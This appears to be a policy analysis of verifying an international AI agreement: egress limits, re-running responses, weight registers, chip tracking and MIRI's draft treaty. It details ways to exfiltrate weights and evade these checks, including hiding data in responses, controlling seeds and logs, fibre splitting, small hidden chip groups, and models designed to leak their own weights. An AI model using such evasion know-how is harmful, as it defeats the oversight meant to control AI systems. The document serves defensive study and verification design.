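The ten questions often fail to correct the small model's mistakes. They corrected 23% to 72% of them on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On school maths problems that it had got wrong and the large model had solved, it corrected 23% with the large model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. On competition maths problems, it did slightly better when it answered its own questions.

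Lossless compression is closer to practical use, but it requires both copies of the small model to make exactly the same predictions. Rinberg and colleagues warn that even a small difference can make the rest of a message unreadable.

Compression and re-running deal with different attacks. Compression helps against an attacker who takes over the whole connection, because the limit can be ten times lower. It helps much less against one who hides data in genuine responses, because lossless compression preserves every token choice. On these figures, a service that used both could expect an attacker to need at least 10 days to send out a 1-terabyte model openly, and more than 200 days to do it without being noticed.

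Anthropic already uses egress limits, and Rinberg and colleagues cite its May 2025 announcement of new security measures. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote all three papers on re-running and compression. Anthropic's limits are meant to stop thieves, who don't control the settings.

### When the operator is the suspect

A company that sets its own egress limit can also raise it, so under an agreement the verifier would need its own equipment where the cables leave the building, with seals that both sides can inspect. The equipment would only have to count bytes, not read the traffic, so it would work just as well on encrypted data. A transmitter that physically can't exceed the agreed rate would be safer still, since nobody could raise the limit by changing a setting.

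Every connection has to pass through this equipment. If inspectors limited the main connection to 10 megabits a second but overlooked a 1-gigabit line for remote maintenance, a terabyte could leave in 2.2 hours instead of nine days. They would have to trace every cable into the building, look for new ones regularly, and check for radio links.

Re-running responses requires even more control. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the inference server but the company still controls everything around it. If the operator is the suspect, it could break most of their assumptions.

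| What the method assumes | What the operator could do | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| An honest server re-runs the responses | Change its results | A server that both sides control |
| A log records every input, output and seed | Leave out or alter entries | Recording equipment at the boundary |
| Nobody can predict which responses will be checked | Learn the selection in advance | Selection by the verifier after the response is logged |
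| The attacker can't choose the random seed | Choose it | Seeds from a source that both sides trust |
| Nobody steals servers or drives | Remove them | Guards and searches at every exit |

Rinberg and colleagues also exclude models that reveal their own weights as intended behaviour. An owner could design its model to do this, whereas a thief has to work with the model the company built. Inspectors would therefore have to test for this behaviour before adding a model to the register, because a re-run would only confirm that the model had worked as designed.

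When a company is guarding its own weights, the delay gives its security team time to notice a theft and disconnect the servers. Under an agreement, the verifier has to watch for alarms and have the authority to act on them, because the company's management may have ordered the theft.

Even an undetected leak may be too slow to be worth much. If a copy of Anthropic's model from February 2026 had taken 200 days to leave, it would have arrived in late summer, when Claude was leading far more of the company's research. The delay would matter less if the copy went to a state with no better model, or if AI progress slowed down.

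A daily limit on outgoing data protects smaller files much less. At 5 GB a day, a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each (35 GB) would take a week to leave. The add-ons used to fine-tune large models are smaller still, and *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a typical one at 10 to 200 megabytes. At a site with a limit of 1 GB a day, a 100-megabyte add-on could leave in 2.4 hours.

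### Memory cards

None of these limits stops someone from physically carrying the weights out. A technician who left with a one-terabyte memory card every day would move as much data as a continuous 93-megabit-a-second connection, so a 10-megabit limit would be pointless at a site that allowed this.

Searching people is unlikely to be enough, because a memory card weighs less than a gram and metal detectors could easily miss it. Preventing anyone from writing to a card would be more reliable. Operators could order servers without accessible ports, keep them in locked cages, and do most maintenance remotely over the monitored network. When someone had to open a cage, an inspector could go with them, count the parts that went in and came out, and reseal the cage.

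A rule that nothing containing storage may leave intact would be expensive for the operator, because manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty and companies resell old servers. It would also stop staff from sending a faulty server away for repair.

Encrypting the drives would help if the operator didn't have the key. But a 32-byte key is only 64 hexadecimal characters, which fits on a slip of paper, so no search of people or their belongings could reliably keep it in the building.

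### Moving weights between declared sites

Strict limits would also block transfers that the agreement allows. A developer may train a model in one data centre and run it in 20 others. At 10 megabits a second, sending the 1,050 GB version of Mistral Large 4 would take almost 10 days for one site and more than six months for all 20 in turn. For occasional transfers, inspectors could accompany an encrypted drive to each site. A developer that released a new version every month would need 20 deliveries each time, which would be slow and costly.

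Some work needs constant transfers of weights. In reinforcement learning, for example, the servers that attempt the tasks need the latest weights. If those servers were in another data centre and received a new 1,050 GB version every ten minutes, the connection would have to carry 14 gigabits a second.

Training one model across several data centres can require sending out even more data. At 16 bits per parameter, a complete set of changes to Mistral Large 4's weights would take up 2.1 terabytes. Sending one every hour would require 4.7 gigabits a second, and sending one every minute would require 280 gigabits a second, though developers could reduce this with compression. An egress limit gives no protection on a connection used this way, because each legitimate transfer is as large as a stolen copy of the model.

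In the online discussion of Cankaya's verification design, a reader suggested checking where the data goes instead of limiting how much is sent. Every site in the training run would be monitored, and the hash of anything that left one site would have to match the hash of something that arrived at another. It could work like this:

1. Equipment at the first site divides the outgoing data into blocks, hashes each one, and records its number and destination.
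2. Equipment at the second site hashes the blocks as they arrive.
3. The verifier compares the two lists without seeing the data. If a block is on the first list but not the second, the operator has to explain where it went.

Cankaya considers the connections between sites a difficult case, because they carry so much data and run through places that are hard to guard. He suggests tapping randomly selected fibres so the operator can't predict which ones the verifier will check. He also expects future data centres to be large enough that developers won't need to spread the main training run over several sites.

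Random taps could easily miss a single theft. At 100 gigabits a second, Mistral Large 4 takes 84 seconds to cross one fibre. If inspectors tapped a different one of 100 fibres each minute, they would have about a 2% chance of tapping the right one during the transfer. They could improve on this by counting the bytes at both ends of every fibre, which is much easier than hashing everything, and using the taps to check the contents.

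A more basic weakness of matching is that it doesn't detect data being copied on its way between sites. A device that splits the light in a fibre can send one copy to the declared data centre and another to a hidden building, and the hashes at both ends will still match. The sites therefore have to encrypt the data before it leaves, with keys the operator can't read.

The burden on ordinary business would depend on how many sites a developer uses. Developers rent chips from several cloud providers and move work to wherever chips are available. Under this scheme, they could send weights only to sites that already had the verifier's equipment, so they couldn't rent spare capacity elsewhere at short notice. They would also have to stop installing models on customers' own servers, unless those customers accepted inspections. A hospital that runs a model on site to keep patient records private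 would have to let inspectors in or send the records to a declared data centre.

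## Which models and chips would the accounts miss?

The inspectors could account only for copies made after they arrived, even if every hospital let them in. Developers have been copying weights between servers, backups and laptops for years, and anyone can download some capable models. The people running a hidden site might also make their own substitute for a model they couldn't copy.

### Copies older than the register

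When a register opens, developers declare their models and inspectors count the copies at declared sites, but the inspectors can't find out how many copies someone made the week before. Nuclear inspectors can measure changes in the impurities in some old reactors' graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactors produced, but copying a file leaves no such mark on the original. The main evidence would be old access logs, which the developer wrote and could have edited.

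A state that expects to sign an agreement can also copy its models beforehand, since negotiations take months and copying a model takes hours at most.

Hidden copies normally lose value as newer models overtake them, but an agreement that limits training could prevent that. Scher's 2026 paper builds on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than that. Under such a ban, the most capable models would probably be those trained before it, and a hidden copy of one would stay near the frontier for as long as the ban held.

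### Models that anyone can download

Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. So even if a verifier accounted for every copy of a closed model, a hidden site could probably download a comparable open-weight model about four months after the closed model's release.

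Some thefts would take longer than that. If limits on outgoing data made a leak take 200 days, the thief would do better to wait 120 days and download an open model.

The accounts are useful for longer if a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. With three months of internal use, the accounts would protect the model's lead for about seven months. Open models' lag may also be longer for research than for the general abilities that most benchmarks measure. If the four-month lag applied to research too, open models could lead as much of Anthropic's work around December 2026 as Claude led in August. Nobody can check this directly, because Anthropic's index covers only Claude.

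An agreement could lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models by stopping the release of new open-weight models. If closed models kept improving, the lag would grow by a month every month, and the accounts would become more valuable. If all frontier training stopped, the lag would stay roughly the same. Nobody could recall the models that people had already downloaded, and Scher and colleagues don't try to stop people from using them.

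The rule would also have to bind most countries with capable developers, because a developer outside it could catch up and publish its weights. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

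### Imitating or retraining a model

A party that can query a closed model can use the answers to improve an open model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model had made them much better at mathematics and programming.

At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples would come to 4 billion tokens, or 8 GB at two bytes per token. That could leave a data centre in 18 hours under a limit of 1 megabit a second, whereas the 1,050 GB of Mistral Large 4 would take more than three months. Re-running the responses wouldn't expose the theft, because each one would be a genuine answer from the registered model.

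Fine-tuning on these examples takes little computing power. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active parameters, this gives about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in roughly a day by training a small add-on.

A model trained to imitate another learns mainly what the examples cover, so answers to maths problems may not teach it to plan experiments. A verifier could watch for outsiders who send the original model unusually many questions, but this would not help much against the model's owner, who can collect answers from its own everyday work.

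The computing needed to train a comparable model from scratch also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce it by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to Mistral Large 4 and the hidden site with 520 chips.

| Progress since the original training run | Chip-days needed | Time on 520 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228,000 | 438 days |
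| One year | 76,000 | 146 days |
| Two years | 25,300 | 49 days |
| Three years | 8,400 | 16 days |

The trend may not continue at that rate, and progress can come in jumps. According to the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Their draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training. But a covert team of research agents might look for such improvements.

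Keeping the weights from a party with 520 hidden chips would delay it by a little over a year at most. A party with only four hidden chips would need almost six years to retrain the model, even after three years of progress. Weight accounting is therefore most useful against parties with few hidden chips, and the number a party can hide depends on how well inspectors track chips.

### How many chips would have to refuse?

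A stolen file would be of little use if nearly every capable chip blocked unlisted models. That is a demanding standard, though. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

Suppose the world had 20 million H100s, a round number chosen for illustration. At 1.4 agents per chip, the leftover chips could run:

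| Share of chips covered | Chips left over | Agents they could run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 million | 2.8 million |
| 99% | 200,000 | 280,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 99.9999% | 20 | 28 |

If the accounts covered 99.9% of chips, the rest would be enough for a workforce almost as large as Anthropic's, but only if one party collected them all. A thousand chips scattered among a thousand universities are much less dangerous than a thousand in one military building, so inspectors need to know who holds the uncovered chips as well as how many there are.

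Older chips lack the necessary controls. Manufacturers could add some through software updates, but owners could decline to install them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing existing chips with secure new ones might take four years. They hope that adding security devices to existing chips would take one to two years, provided authorities already knew where the chips were. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so coverage would improve over time, but a covert project could keep using old ones longer.

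Smuggled chips are harder to find because sales records lead only to the last legal buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 140,000 agents. They suggest finding these chips by infiltrating smuggling networks, monitoring repair shops and rewarding whistleblowers.

Consumer hardware may make this approach unworkable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that restrictions might be feasible, though very difficult, if running a model took more than 64 advanced chips. If a model could run on consumer hardware, controlling all of that hardware would probably be impossible. Mistral Large 4 needs far fewer than 64 chips, and its most compressed versions fit on a desktop computer. Restrictions on data-centre chips could still help if consumer machines ran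 the model too slowly to support many agents.

### Testing MIRI's limits

The MIRI draft exempts small groups of chips. In the November 2025 version, parties must declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network.

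Scher and colleagues chose this limit mainly with training in mind. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's threshold for banning a training run. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a party could get around the limit by spreading thousands of chips over many small sites and training a model over the internet. The draft already banned this, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny any connection to the others. In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI expects the change to nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and to require five times as many sites.

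The new limit makes no difference to a hidden group of 16 H100s, which has exactly 1,280 GB and so exceeds neither limit. This group could run Mistral Large 4 and about 22 agents. The memory limit does reduce the number of newer chips that can stay unmonitored:

| Chip | Largest exempt group, November 2025 | Largest exempt group, April 2026 | Agents, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 22 and 22 |
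| H200 | 16 | 9 | 22 and 12 |
| GB300 | 6 | 4 | About 230 and 110 |

A GB300 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit computing speed of an H100, so six fit under the original limit. Each has 288 GB of memory, so only four fit under the new one. The agent numbers for GB300s assume that a small group is as efficient as the 72-chip rack in the AA-AgentPerf test. A small group would probably be less efficient, so the numbers may be too high. Each agent in the test had at most 4.8 GB of working memory. With the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 loaded, four chips have 542 GB left, enough for about 110 agents.

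Memory is a better measure than speed for a limit on hidden inference, because the whole model has to fit in memory. But to exclude the 4-bit version, the limit would have to be below 610 GB. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 H100s is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. That limit, eight H100s, would allow 640 GB, which would leave the 4-bit version enough working memory for about one agent. A 2-bit version would leave enough for at least eight agents, if it were still good enough for research.

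The wording about memory also needs to be more precise. MIRI refers to "accelerator memory" in the revised definition but to "high-bandwidth memory" in its explanation. Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each would exceed 1,280 GB if "accelerator memory" is read broadly, but they wouldn't count if only high-bandwidth memory does, because they use a different type.

The limit on connection speed was designed for training and would hardly affect agents in separate buildings. Twenty-two agents each writing 30 tokens a second produce about 11 kilobits a second in total, less than a two-millionth of the 25 gigabits a second allowed. They could share code and results over an ordinary internet connection. The draft forbids separate groups from working together, but inspectors would have to find the groups and show that they were connected.

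MIRI expects a secret training network to need tens of thousands of sites and so many technicians that someone would probably report it. Running 30,000 agents would take about 1,340 groups of 16 H100s, costing around $670 million in 2025 prices, or about 270 groups of four GB300s. A smaller research team could use a handful of sites and far fewer technicians.

If someone did report a site, Scher and colleagues would allow a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Those searches might keep the chips there, but the operator would have time to erase the weights. Inspectors might then find two servers that the draft allows anyone to own.

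The suspected country might also be able to block the inspection. The draft requires its executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to approve inspections by consensus, and it allows at most 20 inspections a year in any country. The version on the book's website instead has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. One country would have a harder time blocking a majority vote, but the United States and China might be less willing to accept that rule.

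### Existing models under the draft

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement began. Large clusters would need supervision to run them, but small groups of chips would not. The draft would require approval for further training of these models above 10^22 operations and ban it above 10^23.

A hidden group of 16 H100s could reach the first of these limits in 7.3 days and the second in 73 days. The draft also doesn't specify whether several rounds of training on one model count together. If they don't, a developer could stay just below 10^22 each time and keep improving a model without asking anyone.

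For new models that need approval, developers would have to give inspectors the training code, supervised access to the data and, on request, checkpoints including the finished model. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. These rules would help inspectors check what a developer had trained, but the draft doesn't create a register of weights or require anyone to list copies or keep them in particular places.

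The draft's withdrawal rule also doesn't mention weights. A state that left the agreement would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during a 12-month notice period, but it could keep its models, including any it had trained under inspection.

Scher and colleagues concentrated on training partly because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't clearly seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that if developers trained a model that could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Whether that counts as substantial automation is debatable, but the case for leaving existing models largely alone is weaker than when MIRI wrote the draft.

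### Chips, weights or neither?

One argument for tracking chips before weights is that few companies make chips. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factories to declared data centres. They have no comparable place to start tracking weights, and nobody can control the open-weight models already released.

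Existing chips would take longer to register. The MIRI timetable calls for registering clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters within two years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. So chip tracking is weakest for groups with enough chips to run a copied model but too few to train one.

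That weakness is the main reason to confine weights to a few guarded sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that confining them may be the only chance to monitor inference. They want work to begin early because security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years to build. They also support tracking chips, and the two approaches can be used together. Chip tracking suits a limit on large training runs, while an agreement about research agents also needs some control over weights.

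No one has shown that either approach can withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent technical checks on chips until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin sooner. But the value of whistleblower programmes and interviews depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and very few people would need to know about two servers in a basement.

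Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach because it also reveals more secrets. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand still more access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

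Weight accounting could start the same cycle. A register of every checkpoint would reveal how often a developer trained models, and an inventory of copies would show where it ran them. Daley wants inspected states to be able to check exactly what a monitoring system collects. But he considers it conjecture whether monitoring AI chips can separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the opponent is a state. He also cautions that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

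Daley still supports limited checks on large training runs, because these use a lot of chips and power and so can give early warning. This argument doesn't apply to a hidden copy of a finished model, which needs much less equipment and can be used as soon as it is loaded.

Tracking chips and confining weights together helps because a covert project needs both chips and weights. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of hiding enough chips and a 50% chance of keeping an unrecorded copy of a model. If those chances are independent, it has a 15% chance of doing both. But if it can download an open model that is good enough, it no longer needs the copy, and its chance of success rises to 30%. Confining weights therefore helps most while a model is well ahead of anything people can download. Chip tracking remains useful after that, but only if it can find groups of chips as small as those needed to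 run the model.
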